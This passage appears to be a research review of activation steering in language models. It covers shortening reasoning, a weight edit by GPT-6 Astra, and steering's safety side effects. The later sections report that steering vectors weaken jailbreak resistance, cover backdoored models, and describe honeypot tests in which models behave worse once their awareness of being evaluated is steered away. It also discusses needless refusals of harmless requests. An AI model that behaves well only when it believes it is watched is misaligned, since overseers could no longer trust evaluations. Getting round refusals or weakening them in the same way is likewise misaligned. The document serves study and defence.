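| Three random vectors | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

The random vectors made the answers longer, so adding a vector of this norm does not by itself shorten reasoning. However, the comparison used only three random vectors, matched by norm but not by KL divergence. Reversing N gives further evidence that direction matters. At a quarter of full strength, −N made answers 35% longer and raised the number of doubt paragraphs per answer from 28.7 to 53.2.

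A judge model that wasn't told which solutions came from steering accepted 83.5% of the correct steered solutions as worked examples for a student, compared with 85.0% of the correct unsteered ones. This small difference is some evidence against the possibility that the model stopped early because steering had damaged it.

### The cost rises with difficulty

MATH-500 grades its problems from level 1 to level 5. VERS lost 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 2.0 and 8.2 points at the five levels, so the hardest 27% of the problems account for about 72% of the total loss. The same pattern appears on 128 competition problems, which each model answered eight times:

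| Model | Unsteered accuracy | Accuracy change, points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
| 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

Neither a larger model nor weaker steering reliably avoids the loss. With steering at half strength, the 1.7B model still lost 5.6 points. None of the steering and early-stopping methods that Vitenko ran on these problems met the 2-point margin. The comparison doesn't include a concision prompt, even though the prompt had already done better than VERS on the harder GSM8K questions.

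This is probably because hard problems need some of the checks that steering removes. To see how often checks help, Vitenko stopped the unsteered 1.7B model before and after each of 43,539 episodes of doubt on MATH training problems and forced it to answer. The answer went from wrong to right in 1.8% of the episodes, stayed right in 41% and stayed wrong in 56%.

A good method would leave that 1.8% alone. A probe on the activations could predict fairly well where a useful check was about to start, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vitenko therefore switched steering off wherever the probe predicted a useful check, and compared this with switching it off at random for about the same share of paragraph breaks. Random skipping is an important control because steering less could recover some accuracy even if the probe's predictions were useless. The probe version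 was 1.0 point less accurate than random skipping (interval −2.7 to +0.6) and saved 20.1% of tokens instead of 29.5%.

### Other ways to shorten reasoning

Vitenko also ran three published methods on 400 further MATH problems, using the 1.7B model. NoWait bans words such as "Wait". SEAL steers the model away from paragraphs of reflection and towards paragraphs that carry out a step. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at each "Wait" and stops the reasoning once the model is more than 95% confident. The token count for DEER includes its trial answers.

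| Method | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 37.6% | −2.94 |
| VERS | 32.2% | −3.12 |
| Word ban everywhere | 30.5% | −5.06 |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 |
| Word ban at paragraph breaks only | 24.8% | −2.62 |
| SEAL's vector, with the places and strength of half-strength VERS | 19.5% | −2.25 |
| SEAL, tuned | 18.6% | −1.75 |
| SEAL, default | 16.4% | −1.06 |

Half-strength VERS looks like the best of the steering methods. Vitenko listed it as a second setting before the runs, so it wasn't chosen after seeing the scores. It saves 10 points more than SEAL's vector applied at the same places and strength, so the difference comes from the vector rather than the schedule. DEER saves more than full-strength VERS at about the same accuracy, without changing the activations. All of these methods fail the 2-point margin against the unsteered model.

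In a separate test, Vitenko let the model reason until it gave the same answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 points compared with letting the model continue. Continuing with VERS cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and changed accuracy by −0.3 points (interval −3.2 to +2.7).

### The same vector in larger Qwen3 models

Training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so Vitenko reused N in larger models. A linear map between the two models' activations, fitted on about 46,700 positions in text processed by both models, converts N into a direction in the larger model. Vitenko used the same procedure for each model but chose a new strength each time on development questions.

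On the 400 MATH problems, the converted vector saved 31.9% of tokens in the 8B model, 30.2% in the 30B model and 35.1% in the 235B model. Random directions sent through the same maps made answers 3.5% to 7.2% longer, which rules out the maps as the source of the savings. A mean-difference vector built inside the larger model saved 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B model.

Accuracy fell by only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 points, well inside the 2-point margin. But that margin is generous for models that already score between 97.8% and 99.2%. For the 235B model, losing 0.8 points doubles the error rate from 0.8% to 1.6%, and losing 2 points would more than triple it. The results for the larger models also include no concision prompt, so we don't know whether steering the 235B model shortens its reasoning more than asking it to be brief.

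### Backtracking and other habits

Some researchers use steering to change reasoning habits themselves. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They targeted backtracking (dropping one approach and trying another), expressing uncertainty, testing examples and bringing in outside knowledge.

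GPT-4o labelled these habits in 500 chains of reasoning. For each label, the team took the average activation over the passages with that label, subtracted the average over all the text, and scaled the resulting vector to the length of a typical activation. They chose the layer by estimating how much the vector at each layer would change the next-token probabilities. They then added and subtracted the vectors on 50 new tasks, using greedy decoding and a limit of 1,000 tokens.

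Adding the vectors for backtracking, uncertainty and example testing increased the share of text that showed each behavior, and subtracting them reduced it. These opposite effects are decent evidence that the sign matters. The main results include no random-vector control, no prompt control and no measure of whether the answers were right. Without that measure, more backtracking could mean that the model caught more errors or just that it hesitated more.

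Vitenko's measurements suggest that the random control matters for this kind of outcome. One random vector made the answers on MATH-500 longer but still removed 33% of the detected doubt, slightly more than the concision prompt (29%). Apparently, a vector with the same norm as the activation can change how often a model writes "Wait" even if the vector is unrelated to doubt.

Detectors can also miss the habit. Vitenko counted doubt by searching for English words and phrases, so the count missed a case where banning those words made the model continue checking in Chinese. At full strength on competition problems, steering made the 1.7B model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers, so some of the doubt counted as removed may still be there. Vectors that remove similar amounts of doubt can also shorten the reasoning by different amounts. In a test on 150 questions, N and the mean-difference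 vector both removed about 90% of doubt paragraphs, but N shortened the typical chain of thought by 55% and the mean-difference vector by 27%.

GPT-4o's labels are more flexible than a word list, but Venhoff and colleagues used them both to build the vectors and to score the results. If GPT-4o labels any sentence that begins with "Wait" as backtracking, steering with the vector will produce such sentences and GPT-4o will count them as successes. Human labels on some of the steered text would show how much this matters.

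### A trained vector and a one-word prompt

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for higher accuracy. The model attempts mathematics problems, and training adjusts the vector to make right answers more likely while the model's weights stay fixed. They trained one vector at a time, at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested on six mathematics benchmarks at temperature 1. They averaged three runs, with 32 answers per question on the three small benchmarks, so random token choice is unlikely to explain large gains.

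Vectors at most layers helped. In Qwen, the vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and full training. No later layer can process this vector, so it can only make tokens more or less likely. The team found that it mostly affected the first token of the answer, where it made the word "To" more likely.

They then added "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the model without any vector. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Perhaps answers that begin "To solve this" tend to work through the problem properly. In Llama the favoured word was "Step", and with greedy decoding that one-word prefix did better than the last-layer vector.

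This is one of the most informative prompt controls in the literature because the researchers identified what the last-layer vector did and then reproduced it with a word. An ordinary instruction to reason carefully might not have revealed this effect. The control covers only the last layer. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer produced a larger gain, and it favoured words about process and structure throughout the answer, such as "calculations" instead of "solution".

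At temperature 1, no single-layer vector performed as well as a set of vectors trained together at all layers, but several did with greedy decoding. Steering every layer therefore seems to help partly by making the model's token choices less random, which a lower temperature would also do.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a looping model

A result from Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) attracted wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights, without training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

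Before the edit, the small model failed mostly because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. It reached the 32,768-token limit on 93% of the problems before the edit and on 33% after. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the instructions to Astra had named looping as a possible problem. They also argue that Astra's edit is a form of activation steering, and the algebra supports this.

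Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, one member of each pair reasoning productively and the other going round in circles. It subtracted the average activation for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a contrastive vector u, much as in CAA. Astra then edited the matrix W that produces the MLP's output at layers 15 and 19. Each column w of W is a vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream in a varying amount. For 64 columns in each layer, Astra replaced w with

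w − 6(u·w)u

If a column used to add 0.1 along the looping direction u, it now adds 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. The rest of the column stays the same. At each token the edit therefore changes the residual stream by

h′ = h + s·u

where s depends on how active the 64 columns are. This is steering along one fixed direction with a strength that varies from token to token, as in Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt imitation. The only difference is that the arithmetic sits inside the weights. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, checked the published weights and found that a single direction accounts for nearly all of the change. The edited columns also wrote 40% to 56% more along that direction when the model was looping, so the edit pushes hardest when the model needs it.

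The published logs include a random-direction control. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, lists the results on training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All columns, multiplier 1 | 33% |
| All columns, multiplier 3 | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, multiplier 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

The gap between 12.5% and 33% or more is good evidence that the direction matters, but the log includes only one random direction, and each edit was tested on a different batch of problems. The control may also have been too weak. The formula changes each column in proportion to how much it already writes along u. If Astra used the same formula for the random direction, the columns probably wrote less along it, which would have made the edit smaller.

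The more damaging control is to run the unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B with its long "thinking" mode off, which is the default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with thinking off at the same token limit. The edited model's 48.1% is in the middle of that range. Syed measured 41.0% for the unedited model with thinking off and 37.2% for the edited one. The edit therefore repairs a faulty thinking mode and adds little or no mathematical ability. Takehi and colleagues' own test on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, fits this reading. Astra's edits raised that model's mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

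### What else stops the loops

If the problem is looping, many other interventions might fix it. Syed trained small sets of weights on the model's own correct answers, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The unedited model scored 15.4% in thinking mode. Training 1,398 well-chosen weights raised this to 42.9%, while training 1,398 random ones gave 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, a little more than Astra changed, random weights gave 43.4% and well-chosen ones 45.5%. That many weights is still a tiny share of the model, but the choice of weights hardly matters at that size if training can set their values.

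Syed also traced part of the trained edit to a plain steering vector. Some internal channels of the model have almost the same value at every token. If such a channel has the value μ and training changes its output column by Δ, the edit adds about μΔ to the residual stream at every token. Syed computed these vectors for the first three layers of an edit confined to four such channels, then added them to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model scored 45.8% with the three vectors, 42.7% with the edited weights and 11.5% with neither. With so few problems, the first two scores are effectively equal. Syed did not include random vectors of the same length as a control, though this would have been easy.

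The ranking of the edits depends on the token limit, so either edit could look clearly better in a study with a single limit. Astra's edit scored 6.7% at about 4,000 tokens, 27.5% at 16,000 and 52.1% at 32,000 in Syed's runs. The 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% at 4,000 and 45.7% at 32,000.

Adding half of Syed's larger edit to Astra's gave 62.2% at the highest limit, with about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Syed tried three strengths on MATH-500 itself, so this score is probably a little high, but a quarter of the edit also did well (59.8%). The 62.2% score is the only result here clearly above the thinking-off scores. It may be a real gain in reasoning, but the thinking-off scores come from other runs with different settings, so a comparison within one run would be more convincing.

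Repeating Astra's search also gives mixed results. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the search 16 times across seven benchmarks and two model sizes. Three separate searches on the same small model and mathematics task gained 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points on held-out problems. In six of the 16 runs, Astra kept the original weights. Gains on the development questions predicted held-out gains poorly. For the larger Qwen3.5-9B, the best mathematics edit gained 29.7 points in development but lost 0.35 points on the held-out test, where the unedited model already scored 97.7%. The development problems came from different sources than the test problems, so chance in selecting the edit explains only part of this difference.

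A random control can also help prevent a weak claim. In *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026), Astra tried to improve an already patched model on two tests of spatial reasoning. With the new edit, the model answered 31 of 128 questions correctly on one test and 65 of 200 on the other. With a random change of matched size, it answered 26 and 67 correctly, and with no further change, it answered 34 and 69.

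### Controls in each study

The table lists the controls in each study's main results. Vitenko has two rows because the larger models had fewer controls.

| Study | Aim | Prompt or setting control | Random control | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitenko, 1.7B model | Shorter reasoning | Concision prompt on GSM8K and MATH-500 | Three vectors of equal length | 4, or 8 on competition problems |
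| Vitenko, larger models | Shorter reasoning | None | Random directions through the same map | 4, or 8 on competition problems |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Changed habits | None | None | 1, greedy |
| Sinii and colleagues | Higher accuracy | One-word prefix | None | 3 runs, with 32 answers each on small benchmarks |
| Takehi and colleagues | Higher accuracy | Thinking off, in later re-runs by others | One direction, on training problems | 4 |
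| Syed | Higher accuracy | Thinking off | Random choice of weights, but no random vectors | 1 or 2 |

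## Results on refusal, truthfulness and other safety behaviour

Many safety tests count only one of two possible mistakes. For example, a test may count answers to harmful requests but not refusals of harmless ones, or agreement with mistaken users but not contradiction of correct ones. A vector that made a model refuse everything would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. Showing a safety gain therefore requires a two-sided test, which measures both mistakes with the same vector at the same strength. *SteerCheck* did this by presenting each fact once with a mistaken user and once with a correct one.

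### A vector that only refuses more

Here are some invented refusal rates for one model and two steering vectors:

| Run | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80% | 5% | 2.49 |
| Vector A | 95% | 20% | 2.49 |
| Vector B | 90% | 5% | 2.93 |

On harmful requests alone, vector A looks best, because it cuts the share that the model answers from 20% to 5%. But the model also refuses four times as many harmless requests. The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart from how readily it refuses. Suppose the model gives each request a danger score and refuses above some threshold. If the scores for each kind follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in units of that spread, is

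d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.95) = 1.645 and z(0.20) = −0.842. Vector A leaves d′ unchanged, so it only lowers the threshold for refusing. Vector B makes the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

How many needless refusals vector A causes depends on what people ask. If one request in 100 is harmful, then over 10,000 requests the vector prevents 15 harmful answers and causes 1,485 needless refusals.

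Both the harmless and harmful halves of the test need hard cases. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) gives the example of someone asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, which a cautious model may refuse. The harmful half should include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Ideally, neither half should look like a test, since a model that recognises one may behave differently.

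### A benchmark for side effects

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measure what else changes when steering targets one safety behaviour. The latest version, from 2026, covers 18 datasets and compares five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The team steered for refusal, hallucination and bias, then checked for changes on all the other measures, including sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and political views.

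The benchmark has two scores. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 counts as 0.5. Entanglement is the root mean square of the changes on all the other datasets, so changes of +0.06 and −0.08 give 0.07. Squaring removes the sign, so unplanned improvements count as side effects too.

Refusal was the easiest behaviour to steer, with two methods scoring above 0.5 on Llama and Qwen. But the team was steering the models to stop refusing, so high scores mean that steering weakened their safety. The team did not test steering towards refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse everything, and because the unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that steering can improve refusal.

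Steering against hallucination gave mixed results. For claims with no support in the prompt or the training data, two methods improved Llama's accuracy by about half, but no method worked on Gemma or Qwen. Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap in every case, perhaps because the models already scored well.

Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%. Social behaviours such as sycophancy suffered most, with losses of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination also moved political answers, to the left in Gemma and to the right in Llama. The largest such shifts in the study were 28% to the left and 25% to the right.

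By default, the benchmark excludes any setting whose average KL divergence on ordinary prompts exceeds 0.1. Removing this limit often more than doubled the entanglement, so the side effects depend partly on steering strength. The main results compare each method only with the unsteered model. Steering with a random vector at the same KL divergence would show how much of the side effects would occur whatever the steering direction.

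Siu and colleagues also tried applying steering only when a prompt resembled the prompts it was meant for. This reduced side effects for refusal and hallucination, but worked poorly for bias because the bias questions looked so much like ordinary instructions that the steering switched on too often.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

Goyal and Daumé tested the opposite of a refusal vector. They steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. The examples behind the vectors also included harmful requests with refusals, to preserve the refusals that the models should keep. For the mean-difference vector, the percentages before and after steering were:

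| Model | Harmless but suspicious: answered | Harmful: safe reply | Harmful with jailbreak: safe reply | d′, plain | d′, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 | 2.88 → 2.88 | 1.12 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 | 2.17 → 2.64 | 1.25 → 1.40 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 | 1.74 → 2.63 | 0.59 → 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 | – | – |

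Under jailbreaks, every model became 15 to 28 points less safe. A test with only plain harmful requests would have found little loss of safety. The other four methods also weakened jailbreak resistance in every model, by 5 to 30 points. One of them reduced it by 9 to 25 points even though it removes the overlap between the steering vector and a direction for genuine refusal.

The last two columns apply the d′ formula to these rates, treating safe replies as refusals. In Qwen and Gemma, d′ rose for both plain requests and jailbreaks. These models became slightly better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but lost jailbreak resistance because they refuse less readily. In Llama-3.1-8B, d′ was flat for plain requests and fell for jailbreaks, so steering made the model worse at distinguishing jailbreaks from harmless requests, as well as shifting its refusal threshold. The calculation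 is rough because it combines two measures, the absence of refusal phrases for harmless requests and a harmfulness rating for the others. The smaller Llama answered every suspicious request after steering, so its d′ is undefined.

An operator loses safety either way, but the distinction matters for deciding whether steering itself causes the loss. An instruction to be less cautious might lower the threshold by the same amount and reduce safety just as much. Goyal and Daumé compared steering only with the unsteered model, not with a prompt control or a random direction, so their results don't show whether the loss is specific to steering.

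Tuning may also have widened the contrast between plain requests and jailbreaks. The researchers chose the steering strength that best separated compliance with suspicious requests from compliance with plain harmful ones, without using jailbreak results. The 2,500 jailbreak tests combine 25 jailbreak texts with 100 requests, so the error bars should be calculated with tests that share a jailbreak text as one group.

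Goyal and Daumé suggest that jailbreaks make a model represent harmful requests much as it represents harmless ones. In Qwen, the activations for disguised harmful requests lay close to those for harmless requests, so steering the model towards answering harmless requests would affect both. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a two-dimensional plot of one layer in one model.

Steering for truthfulness showed the same pattern. The aim was to make models follow a supplied passage that contradicts what they learned in training. Steering achieved this, and the models still answered well without a passage. But they also became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading passages.

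### Honesty under a malicious prompt

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, and scored their written answers. They used a malicious system prompt to instruct the model to hide its own mistakes or to dismiss people in distress, then tried to restore honesty or compassion with steering.

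Besides adding a fixed vector, the team tried two methods that steer only some tokens. A classifier trained on good and bad answers supplies a direction u of length 1 and a boundary m. The program computes each token's position along that direction, ρ = h·u, and leaves the token alone if ρ is at or above m. Otherwise it applies one of these changes:

- **Target:** h′ = h + (s − ρ)u, which moves the token to a fixed position s.
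- **Mirror:** h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u, which moves tokens further the lower they start.

With m = 2 and ρ = −1, the mirror method at α = 1 moves the token to 5, as far above the boundary as it was below. At α = 4, the strength used for honesty, it moves the token to 23. A judge model gave these average scores out of 100 on Llama:

| Run | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
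| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Malicious prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Malicious prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Malicious prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Steering reverses most of the drop in scores caused by the malicious prompt, though a good prompt scores higher on both traits. The good prompt replaces the malicious one, so its scores are a target for steering rather than a comparison under the same conditions. A fairer prompt control would keep the malicious prompt and add an instruction to be honest after it.

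The main results also lack a random-direction control. This is a serious gap because the scores above come from steering every token, including those of the malicious prompt. When the team steered only the answer tokens, honesty reached just 38 to 42. The vector may make the model more honest, but it may also garble the malicious instruction, so that the model falls back on its ordinary behaviour. Steering the same tokens with random vectors of matched size would help to distinguish these explanations.

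The honesty test is also one-sided, because in each of its 112 scenarios the model plays an agent that made a mistake. A vector that made the model confess whether or not it had done anything wrong would score well too. Scenarios in which the agent did nothing wrong would distinguish such a vector from one that made the model more honest.

The team chose the settings by sweeping all 80 layers, apparently on the test scenarios, so the scores are probably a little high. Results on other tasks avoid this problem. On MASK, a benchmark whose prompts push models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with the mirror method. For a version of Llama that had become less honest after training on risky financial data, the score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, even though the steering vector came from the original model.

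Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which a few players must deceive the rest. The other players' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. This is weaker evidence of honesty, because the impostors would also lose more often if steering made them play badly.

The methods differed more in their side effects than in their benefits. The fixed vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. The mirror method preserved general ability best. The target method harmed Llama's general ability when steering for honesty, because many ordinary tokens fell below or near the boundary.

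### Harmless aims that weaken refusal

Steering can also weaken refusal when the developer doesn't intend it to. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to build vectors for two ordinary purposes, answering more requests and writing in JSON, a structured data format. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Both vectors worked as intended. On harmless requests, for example, Gemma's refusals fell from 18% to 1%, and its share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

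Both vectors also made the models easier to jailbreak. On a set of 400 harmful requests, automated attacks succeeded nearly 99% of the time in some cases. It isn't surprising that a vector for answering more requests weakens refusal, but the JSON vector was unrelated to safety. Xiong and colleagues attribute its effect to the first few words of the answer. Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases, and steering towards a structured opening makes those phrases less likely. If this is right, asking for JSON in the prompt might have a similar effect, so such a request is the natural prompt control.

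Earlier work by Korznikov and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that random directions can also weaken refusal. A random vector is therefore not a neutral baseline for safety. If a politeness vector raises the jailbreak success rate by ten points and random vectors of the same size raise it by eight, little of the increase is due to politeness.

### The link with the refusal direction

The broadest audit, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026), covers six models: Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. It measures how steering with CAA vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness changes the rate at which the models comply with 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the rate by less than 15 percentage points.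 With one, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50.

General damage to the model would probably weaken refusal whichever vector caused it, so it does not easily explain why some vectors strengthen refusal and others weaken it. The team proposes that a vector's effect depends on its overlap with the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. A vector should strengthen refusal if it points partly along this direction and weaken refusal if it points against it.

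The correlations fit this account. Under one of the jailbreaks, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variation in its effect in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest Qwen model. These figures seem to rest on about nine vectors per model, so they are less precise than they look.

The relationship was steepest in the largest models, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that larger models are more sensitive. But the study multiplied each vector by the same set of strengths without first scaling the vectors to equal length. If vectors in larger models are longer relative to what those models tolerate, the same multiplier would be a stronger push, which would be a simpler explanation for the steeper relationship.

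To test the cause directly, the team removed the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction. This reduced the average change in jailbreak success by 15% to 25% in five models and by 11% in the smallest. So although the refusal direction is a good predictor of which vectors do harm, it accounts for only a small part of that harm. Refusal may involve several directions, or later layers may rebuild the removed part.

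Apparent safety gains should be tested on harmless requests as well as jailbreaks. In the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which overlaps positively with the refusal direction, made jailbreaks less successful but also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The self-awareness vector made jailbreaks more successful and reduced refusals of harmless requests.

### An attempt to remove the cost

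In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried to repair steering vectors by learning which direction to remove. With r as a direction of length 1, the repaired vector is

v* = v − (r·v)r

Training searches for the r that best preserves the model's refusals of harmful requests, under two constraints. The repaired vector must keep nearly the same intended effect as v, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. The study covered three models, three behaviours and seven attack conditions, three of which used attacks that played no part in training. The table gives the average success rate of the attacks, with the worst case in brackets:

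| Run | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk, and the repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of the intended effect on average. On harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals, the refusal rate never rose more than 3.2 percentage points above that of the unsteered model. This is good evidence that a developer can steer these behaviours while avoiding most of the added risk.

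Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. The results don't fully support this, because the repair formula can add a new component as well as remove an old one. For example, if v = (2, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), then r·v = 1.2 and the repaired vector is v* = (1.28, −0.96), which has a component along the second axis that v lacked. In both Qwen models, attacks succeeded less often with the repaired vector than with no steering, so the repair did more than remove a harmful component.

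The study also provides a real counterpart to the invented vector A. For one behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers dropped the constraints one at a time. The table shows changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points except for the intended behaviour, which a judge scored from 0 to 10:

| Vector | Attack success | Intended behaviour | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
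| Original | +18.4 | +1.7 | −1.8 |
| Repaired, both constraints | +1.6 | +1.8 | −1.8 |
| No limit on false refusals | +0.2 | +1.5 | +13.2 |
| No limit on lost effect | −0.7 | −1.3 | +9.8 |
| Neither limit | −0.7 | −4.2 | +50.4 |

Attack success is lowest with the last two vectors, and marginally lower with the last than with the other. Someone who measured only attack success could therefore choose the last vector without noticing that it makes the model refuse about half of the harmless requests it used to answer.

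### Backdoors and a probe that did no better than chance

The outcome of the November 2026 backdoor study by Harabor and colleagues depended on a random-direction control. They ran the study because many models on the sharing site Hugging Face have had their refusals removed. More than 9,000 have names that indicate this, and most come from individuals. Whoever altered these models could also have added a backdoor, and users could not easily tell.

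The team tried to disable known backdoors in 16 models by steering. They took their main steering direction from an earlier Anthropic method that detects backdoored models with a probe built from a handful of simple questions. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models.

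Without the random runs, the team could have credited the probe whenever a backdoor stopped working. The probe's failure also fits the *AxBench* result that probes can detect a concept well but steer poorly. A direction built from the backdoor's own trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger.

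## Steering models that recognise a safety test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is probably being tested, may behave differently. In 2025, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B could distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also classified existing safety evaluations as tests, so those evaluations may already look artificial to the model.

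Testers have responded with an unusual use of steering. They subtract a vector linked to evaluation awareness while the model takes the test, and check whether it behaves worse. If it does, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But there are at least two other explanations, and they predict different results:

| Explanation for the extra misbehaviour | Unrelated vectors in the same test | Awareness vector where the model already believes the situation is real |
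|---|---|---|
| The vector removed awareness | Little effect | Little effect |
| Any push of this size causes misbehaviour | Similar effect | Similar effect |
| The vector also carries something else, such as caution | Little effect | Similar effect |

Random and unrelated vectors therefore test only the second explanation. The last column is harder to fill in because nobody knows for certain what a model believes about its situation.

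Removing test awareness does not necessarily make a model behave worse. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered open reasoning models towards and away from awareness. This changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model and the task.

### Anthropic's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports the company's tests of the model. One test used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one scenario, the model can delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when the system keeps no log. The unsteered model misbehaved in none of the scenarios, but more than 80% of the time it said that it might be in a test.

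Anthropic tried subtracting 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token position:

- Four were sparse-autoencoder features that had become more active on misalignment tests during training, such as "fake or suspicious content".
- Six were other features that looked relevant, for instance because they were active when the model mentioned a test.
- Four were differences between the final-token activations of two prompts. One pair said that the scenario was fictional or real, and another that the assistant was undergoing testing or having a conversation with a user.

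The researchers tuned the strength by hand, looking for large effects without serious damage, and excluded answers that a classifier marked as garbled. Their controls were ten random sparse-autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the ten chosen features. They also ran the awareness vectors on two other tests:

| Test | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, awareness vectors | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
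|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. The random features also did this, though less strongly, and produced no misbehaviour. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that the model is still better behaved than Sonnet 4.

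The financial-crimes result fits this account fairly well. The model seldom mentioned a test in those scenarios, and steering did not make it misbehave, as the first row of the opening table predicts. This is weak evidence, though, because the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it, or may have had no tendency to misbehave there anyway.

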